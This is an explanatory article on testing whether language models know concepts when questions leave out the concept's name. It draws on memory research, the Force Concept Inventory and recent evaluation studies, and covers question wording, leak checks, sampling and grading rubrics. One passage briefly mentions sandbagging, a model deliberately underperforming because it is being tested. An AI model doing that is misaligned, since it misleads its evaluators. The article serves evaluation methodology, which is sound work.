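# Testing whether a language model knows a concept when the question does not name it

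## What it means to know a concept without its name

A name-free question is about a concept but includes neither its name nor any term that gives the name away. People who evaluate language models use these questions to find out whether a model will use a concept that nobody has mentioned. Ordinary exam questions seldom show this, because most of them name the concept, and the name alone may be enough for a model to produce a good textbook paragraph. Outside exams, the person who most needs a concept often has no word for it and can only describe the problem.

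Suppose a school tests its pupils in reading, tutors those with the lowest scores for a term, then tests them again and finds that their scores have risen. A teacher asks a language model why, without mentioning "regression to the mean", the statisticians' name for what may be a large part of the answer. A very low score usually reflects both weak reading and a bad day, and the bad day is unlikely to recur for all the same children. If both tests have the same average and spread, a group's expected distance from the average on the second test is its distance on the first multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.7, pupils who first scored 20 points below average will typically score 14 points below on the second test, a gain of six points even without tutoring.

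When low-scoring students improve after tutoring, a model may credit the tutoring for all of the improvement, yet explain regression to the mean correctly when a question names it. Whether the model knows the concept depends on which of several abilities we mean by "knowing".

### Four abilities

A model names a concept when it produces the term from a description, such as writing "regression to the mean" when given the story of the pupils. It explains the concept when it produces the mechanism in any words, such as writing that some of these children were unlucky the first time and the luck evened out. Both are forms of recall, which here means producing an answer without being shown it.

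A question that doesn't name a concept can test whether a model knows the term or whether it can explain the mechanism. Suppose low test scores rise on a retest because bad luck had lowered the first scores. A model that explains this correctly but never says "regression to the mean" has answered "Why did the scores rise?" but not "What do statisticians call this?" A model can also give the term and then explain it wrongly. If an evaluator asks why the scores rose but grades the answer by searching for the term, the grade doesn't measure whether the model can explain the mechanism.

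Recognition is identifying the right answer or concept once it is shown, for instance by picking "regression to the mean" from a list of four terms. A recognition test can also give the name and ask for the matching description. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested three small language models on 200 everyday objects, looking for objects that a model could not name from a description but could match to the right description out of four when given the name. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, caution that recall and recognition are labels for what a task demands, and do not by themselves imply two separate processes behind the answers.

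Use is applying a concept correctly to a case, whether or not anyone names the concept. A model can recognise a concept and still misuse it. In one case from *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, a character correctly notices that regression to the mean might account for the apparent effect of a training programme. Only a control group could show that regression was the actual cause, but all six models in the evaluation accepted the character's reasoning as conclusive, and one invented a "ceiling effect" as further support. The models did not fail for lack of recall, because the case had already given them the right concept. This is a single case, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a broader study of statistical reasoning, provides similar evidence. The models in that study differed much more in how reliably they applied statistical reasoning than in which concepts they invoked.

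### What the study of human memory supplies

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. When a person fails to recall a word, an observer cannot tell from the failure alone whether the person no longer knows the word or knows it but cannot retrieve it.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, separated availability from accessibility with an experiment on high-school pupils in Toronto. The pupils heard lists of words arranged in categories, with each category name read just before its words (weapons, then bomb and cannon). Half of each class then wrote down the words they remembered on numbered blank lines, while the other half used sheets printed with the category names. Both halves had heard the same list under the same conditions, so any difference in recall had to come from retrieval.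 On the longest list with one word per category, which had 48 words, the category names raised recall by 19.8 words (126 per cent), from about 16 to about 35.

Guessing could explain only a small part of the gain. A pupil who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone used published lists of the words people associate with each category to estimate how often this would happen. On a list where the printed category names helped far less, lucky guesses could account for about 0.16 words of the 1.7-word gain.

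Researchers still use their terms "available" and "accessible". Information is available if it is stored, which in practice means that some cue or test brings it out. It is accessible if the question as asked brings it out without further help. A cue is a small piece of help, such as the category names. In tests of language models, it usually follows a failed answer. Because accessibility depends on the cue, a failure to answer does not by itself show that nothing is stored.

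In the Toronto results, printed category names helped pupils recall words from more categories, but not more words from each category they reached. On the lists with several words per category, pupils remembered an average of 2.32 words per category reached, with or without the names. If something similar holds when a language model answers a question about tutoring, a failure would come from never reaching the topic of chance, which would keep everything the model has stored about that topic out of the answer. This is an analogy, and the pupils were remembering lists they had heard minutes earlier.

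Tulving and Pearlstone thought recognition tests were only partly relevant to finding out what is stored, because the person is shown the whole item and only has to accept or reject it. Such a test cannot show that enough was stored to produce the item. Recognition is also not always easier than recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they could recall them perfectly twice in a row, and then asked them to identify the second words of the pairs. They missed about 10 per cent of the words they had just shown they could recall. Tulving's explanation was that the cues in the recall test had given better access to memory than the cues in the recognition test.

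The closest human equivalent of a name-free question is a procedure from *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966), which studied words that people are sure they know but cannot recall at the moment. Brown and McNeill read definitions of 49 rare words, such as sampan and nepotism, to 56 undergraduates, after removing any word that closely resembled the answer. Students who felt they were about to recall the word wrote down its probable first letter, its number of syllables and any other words that came to mind. This happened 360 times. In 233 of those cases, Brown and McNeill could establish which word the student was trying to recall, so they could score the guesses.

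When the students could not recall a word, they still had its first letter right 57 per cent of the time. For "sampan", their near misses included "Saipan" and "sarong", which sound similar, and "barge" and "houseboat", which have similar meanings. Words that the students offered as similar in sound shared the target's first letter in 49 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for words similar in meaning. Someone in this state over "sampan" knows what kind of boat it is and can also remember part of the word's form, which is separate from knowing the concept.

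Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, concluded that people have the experience about once a week and find the word while still searching for it about half the time. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the state as a feeling, so a test of answers cannot establish that a language model has one. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, borrow the procedure from tip-of-the-tongue research to test language models but decline to attribute the human state to them.

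Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, asked whether people can tell when they know an answer they cannot recall. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe his procedure. A person first tries to answer a general-knowledge question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. If they cannot recall the answer, they predict whether they would recognise it, and then take a multiple-choice test with the options Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, Hart found that the predictions were relatively accurate.

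When people cannot recall an answer, their feeling of knowing it only weakly predicts whether they will recognize it. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 32 students took a four-option multiple-choice test on questions they had missed. They picked the right answer 49 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The rank correlation between their feeling of knowing and their success was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nelson and colleagues attributed this partly to the multiple-choice test, since a person can reach the right option by eliminating the others or by luck. Koriat (1993) attributed it to the feeling itself. He argued that people cannot directly inspect what they have stored and instead judge from whatever comes to mind during the search, so they can feel strongly that they know an answer even when much of what they have retrieved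 is wrong.

### An exam in everyday words

Physics teaching offers a better precedent for concepts than the memory experiments, which were about words. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice exam on Newtonian mechanics that makes students choose between the Newtonian answer and common-sense alternatives. One question concerns two vehicles pushing on each other. The two forces are equal and opposite by Newton's third law, but many students answer that the heavier or more active vehicle pushes harder.

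Physics professors tended to find the questions too trivial to be informative until they saw their own students' scores. More than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students took the exam for the original study. In the regular introductory course at Arizona State University, the average score rose from 52 per cent before teaching to 63 per cent afterwards.

The Inventory deliberately avoids technical language because, as Hestenes (1998) explains in *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, students in examinations often respond to the form of technical terms and not to their meaning. In a typical university course, nearly 80 per cent of students could state Newton's third law at the start, but, judging by the Inventory, fewer than 15 per cent fully understood it at the end. The size of this gap depends partly on the standards chosen, since reciting a sentence is much easier than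 fully understanding it. Even so, most students could recite the law before the course and still did not fully understand it afterward.

Questions in plain words are somewhat less precise. Hestenes reasoned that anyone who really had the concept could resolve the ambiguities, and interviews with students supported this. Other interviews showed that the gap between wording and understanding could persist even among graduate students. Of 16 first-year graduate students in physics, only two properly understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure.

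The Inventory also revealed concepts that students held without having a name for them. Many believed that a moving object carries a kind of internal "go power" that gradually runs out, which historians of physics call impetus. The students never used that word, but the belief influenced which answers they chose.

The Inventory is seriously limited as a model for testing language models because it lists the right answer among the options. Its questions don't name the concepts, but they test whether someone can use a concept with the help of recognition, and they don't test recall. Hestenes and colleagues found in interviews that students fairly often chose the Newtonian option for a non-Newtonian reason. On one question about several forces acting together, a student could answer correctly by believing that the largest force alone determines the motion. They therefore treated all but the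 highest scores as an upper bound on understanding.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

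The program can pick each token in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before the draw, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, at some point in the answer about the pupils, a token leading towards the tutoring has probability 0.8 and a token leading towards chance has 0.2. Greedy decoding would never choose the second token, but sampling at temperature 1 would choose it with probability 0.2. That probability falls to about 0.06 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 0.33 at temperature 2.

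A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the learned distribution, which includes rare material, from the samples that a particular setting draws from it, and attributes much bland, consensus-style output to choices such as greedy decoding or low temperature. Repeated sampling reduces the risk of missing a word that the model can produce. Xia and colleagues took one greedy answer and 20 samples at temperature 1 before they counted a word as one the model failed to produce. A word that appears in 10 per cent of draws has a 35 per cent chance of being absent from 10 samples and a 12 per cent chance of being absent from 20.

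An evaluator who has access to a model's probabilities can learn more from them than from its printed answer. In a memory test where the model had to say whether it had seen an item before, Cao and colleagues took the logarithm of the probability of "old" divided by the probability of "new". The result is zero when the two words are equally likely and moves further from zero as the evidence gets stronger, positive for "old" and negative for "new", whereas the printed answer would show only which word the model chose.

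Many models can also write out reasoning before they answer. That text becomes part of the input for everything after it, so a remark about luck in the reasoning can change the explanation that follows. The model produces both the reasoning and the answer from internal activations, which are long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Activations may carry information that the model never writes out. Cárdenas Piepereit looked in the activations for the name of an object after a model had read only its description, and obtained mixed results. One comparison of activations showed signs of the name in all three small models, as did an experiment that copied activations into another prompt, but another method of reading them stayed near chance.

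### Why a concept may be missing from an answer

Suppose the model tells the teacher that the tutoring worked and does not mention chance. That answer could have at least four different causes.

The model may not have stored the concept, perhaps because the concept was too rare in the training text or the model was too small to retain it. In that case, no cue will retrieve it, though an explanation in the prompt might still let the model work with it.

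A model may also fail because it has stored the concept but does not recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it within its original passage, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it that varied in phrasing and in the direction of asking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without written reasoning. Across the study, reasoning let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know.

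Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as "encoded" if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as "known" only if it answered all four questions correctly. These were also single facts with one right answer each, so the percentages do not transfer to a concept like regression to the mean, which can be phrased correctly in many ways and appears in many forms. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a leading model lacks knowledge of something just because it fails to mention it.

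A model may also recall the concept but leave it out as not worth mentioning. The teacher's question sounds like a request for encouragement or practical advice, and a short answer about good tutoring suits it. If the written reasoning mentions bad luck on the first test but the final answer doesn't, this is the most likely explanation. Without visible reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the model left the concept out or failed to recall it. Asking "could anything else explain it?" may elicit the concept in both cases, because the question invites a fuller answer and also acts as a cue.

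Finally, the model may withhold the concept. The company deploying it may have told it to avoid the subject, or its training may have taught it to. It may also deliberately underperform because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators have to consider this when they test for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but they have little reason to suspect it in a question about reading scores.

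## Writing a question that leaves out the name

A model can also leave a concept out of its answer because the question fits several concepts equally well, and it can answer well without the one the evaluator had in mind. Conversely, the wording can give the concept away, so that the model produces it without having to recall it. Fixing either problem tends to cause the other, because each detail that rules out a rival concept also makes the intended one more obvious.

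### Fixing the target

Before drafting any question, the writer lists what a correct answer must contain. For the reading scores, the answer might have to say, in any words, that bad luck had lowered some of the first scores and that those scores would have risen somewhat without any tutoring. If the aim is instead to test whether the model knows the term, the question must ask for a term.

Answering a question can depend on a concept that the answer doesn't mention. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) asked four multimodal models which continent the biggest land animal lives on. All four correctly answered "Africa", and none mentioned an elephant. An evaluator who searched the answers for "elephant" would have recorded four failures, though the models had probably used the concept to reach their answers.

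### Listing the forbidden words

For regression to the mean, the list of terms to leave out starts with the name and its variants ("regression towards the mean", "reversion to the mean", "regression effect"), the abbreviation RTM, and any word built on "regress" or "revert". It also includes Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who first described the effect, and his phrase "regression towards mediocrity". Textbook phrases such as "extreme scores" and "sophomore slump", the disappointing second season that often follows a brilliant first one, belong on the list too.

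When the question tests whether the model knows the mechanism, the list of terms to leave out also has to include "luck", "chance", "fluke", "noise" and "bad day". They are not part of the name, but each reveals part of the explanation.

A familiar story can reveal the concept even when the question uses none of the forbidden words. Textbooks often illustrate regression to the mean with flight instructors who believed that praise spoiled a pilot's next landing and that shouting improved it. A model trained on those textbooks may recall the term from the story alone. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found 47 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and models tended to score higher on questions that were online. Tutored pupils are also a common textbook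 example. They are adequate for illustration here, but a real test would need a less familiar setting, such as a bakery chain that retrains the staff at the branches with the most complaints.

### Choosing a form

A question can test a concept without naming it by using a definition, a concrete situation or an open request for advice. The table gives an example of each for regression to the mean, along with a version that names it.

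| Form | Wording | What a correct answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What do statisticians call it when people chosen for an unusually high or low measurement turn out less unusual at the next one, although nothing about them has changed? | The term |
| Situation | In September a school tested all its pupils in reading. The 30 lowest scorers averaged 20 points below the school's average, and outside tutors then taught them after school for a term. In December everyone took a different test of equal difficulty, and the same 30 pupils averaged 14 points below. The 30 highest scorers, who had no tutoring, went from 20 points above to 14 above. What could explain both changes? | The mechanism, in any words |
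| Open request | Our school tutored the 30 pupils with the lowest reading scores for a term, and their scores rose by six points. The head teacher wants to pay for the same tutoring next year. What should she think about before she decides? | The mechanism, among other considerations |
| Named version | The story from the situation, ending: How might regression to the mean explain both changes? | The mechanism, in any words |

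The question that gives the definition is the easiest to grade, but it tests only whether a model can find the word for it. The question that describes a situation tests whether the model can recall the explanation when asked for one. The open request doesn't ask for an explanation, so it tests whether the model brings up the concept when it could discuss the budget, the tutors' quality or the pupils' morale instead.

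### Checking that only one concept fits

An earlier draft of the situation might mention only the low scorers and their gain. That draft has at least three good answers besides chance: the tutoring worked, the pupils had practised on the same test, or they were a term older. The version in the table uses a different test in December, which makes practice a less likely explanation, and measures everyone against the school's average, which removes the progress that all pupils made. It also includes the best readers, who fell back, which the tutoring cannot explain. The tutors come from outside and work after school because a reader could otherwise answer that the teachers had neglected the best pupils.

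Mentioning the fall among the best readers makes the question easier, because it is a strong hint that something other than tutoring is at work. The teacher in the original story would probably not have mentioned it. An evaluator can keep the shorter draft as a harder question, but a model that answers it with "practice" has not clearly failed. Even the longer version asks only what "could" explain the changes because, as the training-programme case in *CausalT5k* showed, regression to the mean may fit the facts without being the whole cause.

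To look for other concepts that fit the question, a writer can write down a concept of similar meaning, describe it, and check that the question does not fit it. The test by Cárdenas Piepereit used similar pairs, and its materials matched each of the 200 objects with another of similar meaning that had its own description. For the definition in the table, the closest concept is the "winner's curse", the tendency of a result picked for being the highest to be an overestimate. The definition includes the words "or low" to exclude it.

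An open request for advice has more than one right answer, so the writer checks whether people who know the subject would fault an answer that left the concept out. If they would not, a model's leaving it out is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the concept.

### Listing the acceptable answers

The writer lists the acceptable answers before any model sees the question, because it is hard to keep a model's answers from influencing a list written afterwards. For the definition, the acceptable answers are the variants already on the forbidden list. The writer also has to decide whether to accept "selection bias", which is true but much broader. A strict evaluator would leave it out. For the situation, the list gives examples of explanations that are sufficient. "Some of those children just had an off day in September" is enough if it is followed by the point that this would pass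 without tutoring. "The test was unreliable" is not enough, because it does not explain why the low scores rose and the high ones fell.

### Testing for leaks

Here is a leaky draft of the situation:

> After tutoring, the 30 pupils with the most extreme low scores moved back towards the mean. Could this be a statistical artefact and not a real effect of the tutoring?

A search for the forbidden words finds "mean" and "extreme". Replacing them with "average" and "very" would remove the forbidden words but leave the draft nearly as bad. "Moved back towards the average" still describes the effect, "statistical artefact" still shows what kind of answer the evaluator wants, and a model can still pass by answering "yes". The version in the table fixes these problems. It gives the scores, leaves the model to find the pattern, and ends with a question that can't be answered in one word.

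Testing parts of a question on their own can catch leaks that a word search misses. Balepur and colleagues had three models answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone and then guess what the question had been. They flagged a question as having a shortcut only when the models chose the right option but guessed the wrong question, because a model that works out the real question from the options has done some legitimate reasoning. The closing request is the part of a name-free question to test alone. Without any story, a model may well bring up regression to the mean when asked "Could this be a statistical artefact?", but it should not when asked "What could explain both changes?"

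A story's general vocabulary can also suggest the concept, and a twin question helps check for this. Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of descriptions that ended in the same word. One pair described an elephant and a tree, and both descriptions ended in "trunk", so that word alone could not lead to the right object in both cases. In the twin of the tutoring story, the school picks its 30 pupils by lot, so their first scores should be no unluckier than anyone else's. A model that still offers regression to the mean as an explanation is probably responding to tests and tutors in general.

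The name can also leak through the instructions, worked examples or an earlier question in the same conversation. To prevent the last of these, each version of the question needs its own conversation.

### Writing the version that names the concept

The named version in the table differs from the situation only in its last sentence. If a model explains the mechanism only when the name is there, neither the story nor its plain wording can be the cause of the failure. But the name both supplies a term and reveals that the concept applies. To check only whether the model has the textbook knowledge, an evaluator can add a question that asks it to explain regression to the mean, without a story.

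The two versions should also be framed the same way, either both positively or both negatively. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models abstracts of clinical trials and asked about the treatment either positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). The positive and negative questions led to the same conclusion in 72.0 per cent of pairs. Two answers to the same positive question agreed only 76.2 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of wording. An evaluator who runs each version once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the name.

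### The reverse dictionary

Researchers used the definition form long before they applied it to language models. A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns a word. *GEAR* (2024), which proposes a new method for this task, describes reverse dictionaries as useful to writers, translators and language learners.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what language models can infer from a description. They gave 15 open models descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects from a database called THINGS. Each description followed 1 to 48 solved examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the right word. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the object's name or a synonym listed in the database.

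Accuracy improved markedly with just three examples and levelled off at 12 to 24. With no examples, it averaged 25.2 per cent lower than with 24. These models had been trained only to continue text, so the examples also showed them what sort of answer to give. The version without examples used the awkward phrase "can be called as", which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. On a separate set of 200 descriptions written by people, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters got 74 per cent right, against 43 per cent for an older model that other researchers had trained specially for the task.

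Completely scrambling the word order of the descriptions lowered performance by only 18 per cent. A few content words were often enough to identify the object, so a correct name is weak evidence that a model followed the whole description. A test writer can run the same check by shuffling the words of a question. If the model still answers "regression to the mean", individual words are revealing the answer.

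Recent studies still use this task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) notes that very different descriptions can lead to the same concept. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and a glowing round thing in the night sky both describe the moon. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1 70B did best of the models tested. Both studies concern mostly or only ordinary objects, and *GEAR* warns that success on the two standard sources of test material may not extend to rare or technical terms. An abstract concept such as regression to the mean is even less like the objects tested, because it has no shape or colour to describe.

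### How one study built 2,406 items

Xia and colleagues wanted to study the words that models fail to produce, so they needed definitions that were hard but fair. In a pilot, current models supplied about 90 per cent of the English words found in a large collection of film subtitles, so they took 1,002 of their 1,503 English words from outside that collection. The English definitions came from WordNet, a lexical database, and the 903 Chinese ones from moedict, a digital edition of Taiwan's official Mandarin dictionary.

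They removed proper nouns and then any English definition containing a word that began like the answer, such as "abstaining" for "abstention". In Chinese, they removed notes such as "transliteration of", which gave away loanwords. A filter on word beginnings is easy to automate, but it would not remove a definition of "unhappiness" that contained "happy".

For each item, an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, then collected the acceptable answers, judged whether the definition fit only one word, and wrote a paraphrase that avoided the answer and words related to it. The models under test were given only the paraphrase, so they could not succeed by matching a dictionary entry word for word. Paraphrasing made the task slightly harder for a small Qwen model, which failed on 29.4 per cent of the English paraphrases and 26.3 per cent of the original definitions. These figures do not show whether the originals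 were easier because the model had seen them in training or because they were clearer.

A paraphrase can lose a detail that the definition needed, so the final wording is the one to check for uniqueness. When the judge checked again after paraphrasing, 4.2 per cent of the English items and 7.2 per cent of the Chinese items were no longer unique.

Three of the paper's authors, all graduate students, audited 210 items. Their majority vote agreed with the judge on 92 per cent of decisions about synonyms, 96 per cent of those about paraphrases, and 92 per cent of those about whether a model had defined a given word correctly, but on only 66 per cent of those about uniqueness. The students rejected 14 of the 26 definitions that the judge had called unique, but overturned only 3 of the 24 it had judged not unique. The judge had passed 82 per cent of all the English items as unique, so most of them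 were in the group where it was more often wrong.

A second machine judge would not have revealed the problem. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with Qwen about uniqueness on 90 per cent of a 400-item English sample. A model that finds one fitting word may overlook others, and two models can share that tendency. Test writers who can do only a little human checking should devote most of it to uniqueness.

People also need a written rule for judging whether a definition fits only one word. In a first round, the students' agreement with one another was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Xia and colleagues rewrote the criterion as three steps, agreement rose to 0.74. An annotator first rejects any definition that gives only a broad category and a generic feature. The annotator then tries to name another common word that fits every part of the definition, and rejects the definition if there is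 one. Any definition that passes both checks counts as unique.

The list of acceptable answers also depended on which model was the judge. When Llama wrote its own lists for 299 English items, they matched Qwen's on 61 per cent of the items and were broader on another 28 per cent. Scoring with Llama's lists turned between 5.4 and 7.4 per cent of failures into passes. For their central experiment, the students checked the English failures by hand, confirmed that 330 of the 640 had a single answer, and found that the main result held on those. The same precaution is sensible for any test whose questions have been checked mostly by machine.

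### Whether plain wording is harder in itself

Leaving out technical terms could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to recalling the concept. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) examined this in *From Canonical to Complex*, using 33 four-option undergraduate thermodynamics questions. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, degrade the terminology moderately and severely, then answer every version ten times. It got 52 per cent right with the original wording, 53 per cent after moderate degradation and 49 per cent after severe degradation. Each figure had a run-to-run uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so even the drop to 49 could be chance.

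Accuracy fell much more when the rewording made the logic of the question unclear, to 40 per cent in the moderate version and 43 per cent in the severe one. Length seemed to matter little, since the number of clauses in a question had no significant correlation with accuracy across all the models in the study.

The terminology result is reassuring, but the rewording removed less terminology than it might seem. One question is about a process of an ideal gas, and its severely degraded version is about a "gas step". Both versions keep the symbols ΔU and ΔH, so a model that knows these stand for changes in internal energy and enthalpy still has the technical terms. The degraded version also drops the word "ideal", which removes a physical assumption as well as a technical term.

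In medicine, plain wording lowered some models' scores more. Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025), in *Am I eligible?*, rewrote 50 medical profiles in the language of patients and had four open models judge whether each patient could join a clinical trial. Scores on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, ranged from 64.7 to 73.1 with medical wording and from 56.5 to 71.8 with patients' wording, though the best model's score fell only slightly. Some of the drop may come from missing information, since the rewriting turned "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" into "sclerosis", which could also mean multiple sclerosis. Aguiar rewrote the profiles by hand because GPT-4o and Llama 3, which she tried first, sometimes dropped important facts, such as the patient's gender. Yun and colleagues found that models were not significantly more sensitive to positive or negative phrasing when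 questions used plain rather than technical wording, but they measured only whether answers agreed, not whether they were right.

Rewording a question can change a model's score even when the technical terms stay the same. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and in five paraphrases. On average, models changed their answer between versions for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but their ranking hardly changed. The models may have scored higher on the original questions because those questions were in their training data. Comparing a published question with a new version that leaves out the name may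 therefore measure familiarity with the original wording, so it is better to write both versions from scratch.

Much of this movement does not show up in average accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on open questions in mathematics and general knowledge, with settings that removed random variation between runs. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points between the original questions and their paraphrases. Yet for up to 23 per cent of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across the paraphrases. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, but models also lost correct answers and gained new ones.

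Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original. To check that the meaning was unchanged, they had one model confirm that both versions asked for the same information and a second model confirm that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The same checks would work between several name-free wordings of one situation, but not between a name-free question and its named version, which differ in content by design. With three or four wordings of the reading-score story, an evaluator can see whether a model misses regression to the mean every time or only with particular wordings.

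## Collecting and grading the open answer

The answer to a name-free question is free text and can differ each time the evaluator asks. Before grading, the evaluator has to decide how many answers to collect and what in an answer counts as the concept.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose a model mentions chance in a proportion p of its answers about the tutored pupils. A single answer then omits it with probability 1 − p. If each answer comes from a new conversation with the same settings, the answers are independent, and the probability that all n of them omit it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.10 and n = 20, this is the 12 per cent mentioned earlier. With the same p, an evaluator needs 29 answers to bring it below 5 per cent.

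The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a run of failures. If n draws produce no hits, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 20 draws the limit is 0.139, so zero hits are still compatible with a model that mentions chance in about 14 per cent of its answers. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent takes 59 draws and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299, so few tests can support the claim that a model "never" mentions something.

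If three of the 20 answers mention chance, the best estimate of p is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 38 per cent. The model can produce the concept, but a teacher who asks once will probably not see it. Reporting only that the model "passed at least once in 20" leaves out how often it passed. This measure also magnifies grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts 2 per cent of bad answers, the chance of at least one false hit in 20 bad answers is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 per cent. When there are only one or two hits, someone should read them.

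### A rubric for the mechanism

For the question about the reading scores, a rubric can split the explanation into four elements, none of which includes the concept's name.

| Element | Earns the point | Does not earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores are partly luck | "Some of the lowest scorers had a bad day in September" | "These pupils had extreme scores" |
| The luck does not repeat | "Most of them wouldn't have a bad day again in December" | "Scores go up and down" |
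| The group's average moves back without treatment | "They would have gained some of those points with no tutoring" | "Both groups moved towards the middle" |
| Only a comparison group can show what the tutoring did | "Look at equally weak pupils who had no tutor" | "More research is needed" |

The phrases in the last column are true, but they restate the scores or would fit almost any question. One sentence can earn several points. For example, the "off day" answer accepted in the previous section covers the first three.

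The question asks only what could explain both changes, so an answer can be complete without the fourth element, how to check. That element therefore needs a separate question, such as "How could the school find out whether the tutoring helped?" Because this wording hints that the tutoring may not have helped, the evaluator should ask it only after the model has given its first answer.

Here is an invented answer that names the concept:

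> Regression to the mean, which is well documented in educational testing, explains the pattern in the data. Both groups moved towards the mean between September and December.

It scores zero out of four. The second sentence describes the scores again with the name attached, and nothing in the answer would help the head teacher see why the low scorers might have improved anyway. A second invented answer never uses the name:

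> Some of the kids at the bottom in September were having a rotten day, and some at the top had guessed well. By December the luck had reshuffled, so both lots ended up nearer the middle. They'd have done that without tutors. To know what the tutoring did, you'd need to compare them with pupils who scored just as badly and didn't get any.

The second answer scores four out of four, but a search for the term would have failed it and passed the first. The first model may well understand the mechanism, but its answer doesn't show that. Asking it "How does that work?" would probably reveal whether it does.

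The evaluator can still record whether the name appeared in the answer, in a separate column. *REC-CBM* (2026), which presents a system for grading open answers, uses a similar approach for students' answers about programming, with separate three-point scales for terminology, coverage of the key ideas and depth of understanding. Separate scores reveal weaknesses that a good total can hide. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), a study of students' music analyses, GPT-4o-mini captured students' reasoning more consistently than their use of terminology.

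Without a rule about the name, even experts can disagree widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right result by the right reasoning but never cited Section 1023/1, the provision it relied on. One human examiner gave it a 1 because of the missing citation, while the other two gave it 7 or 8. Three model judges credited the reasoning and lowered the grade one tier for the missing section number. Lawyers do need to cite the law, so the strict examiner's position was defensible. For the reading scores, the evaluator has already decided that the name is not required and has to say so in the rubric.

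### Multiple choice and answer matching

Multiple-choice questions would avoid this grading, but the options alone can give away the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then testing it on items it had not trained on.

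This classifier scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and 83 per cent on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50. That version came out after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the first. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo had written extra wrong options to make the test harder, the classifier scored 41 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing. The right options therefore differ systematically from the wrong ones, but an ordinary model may not exploit the difference when it can also read the question. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

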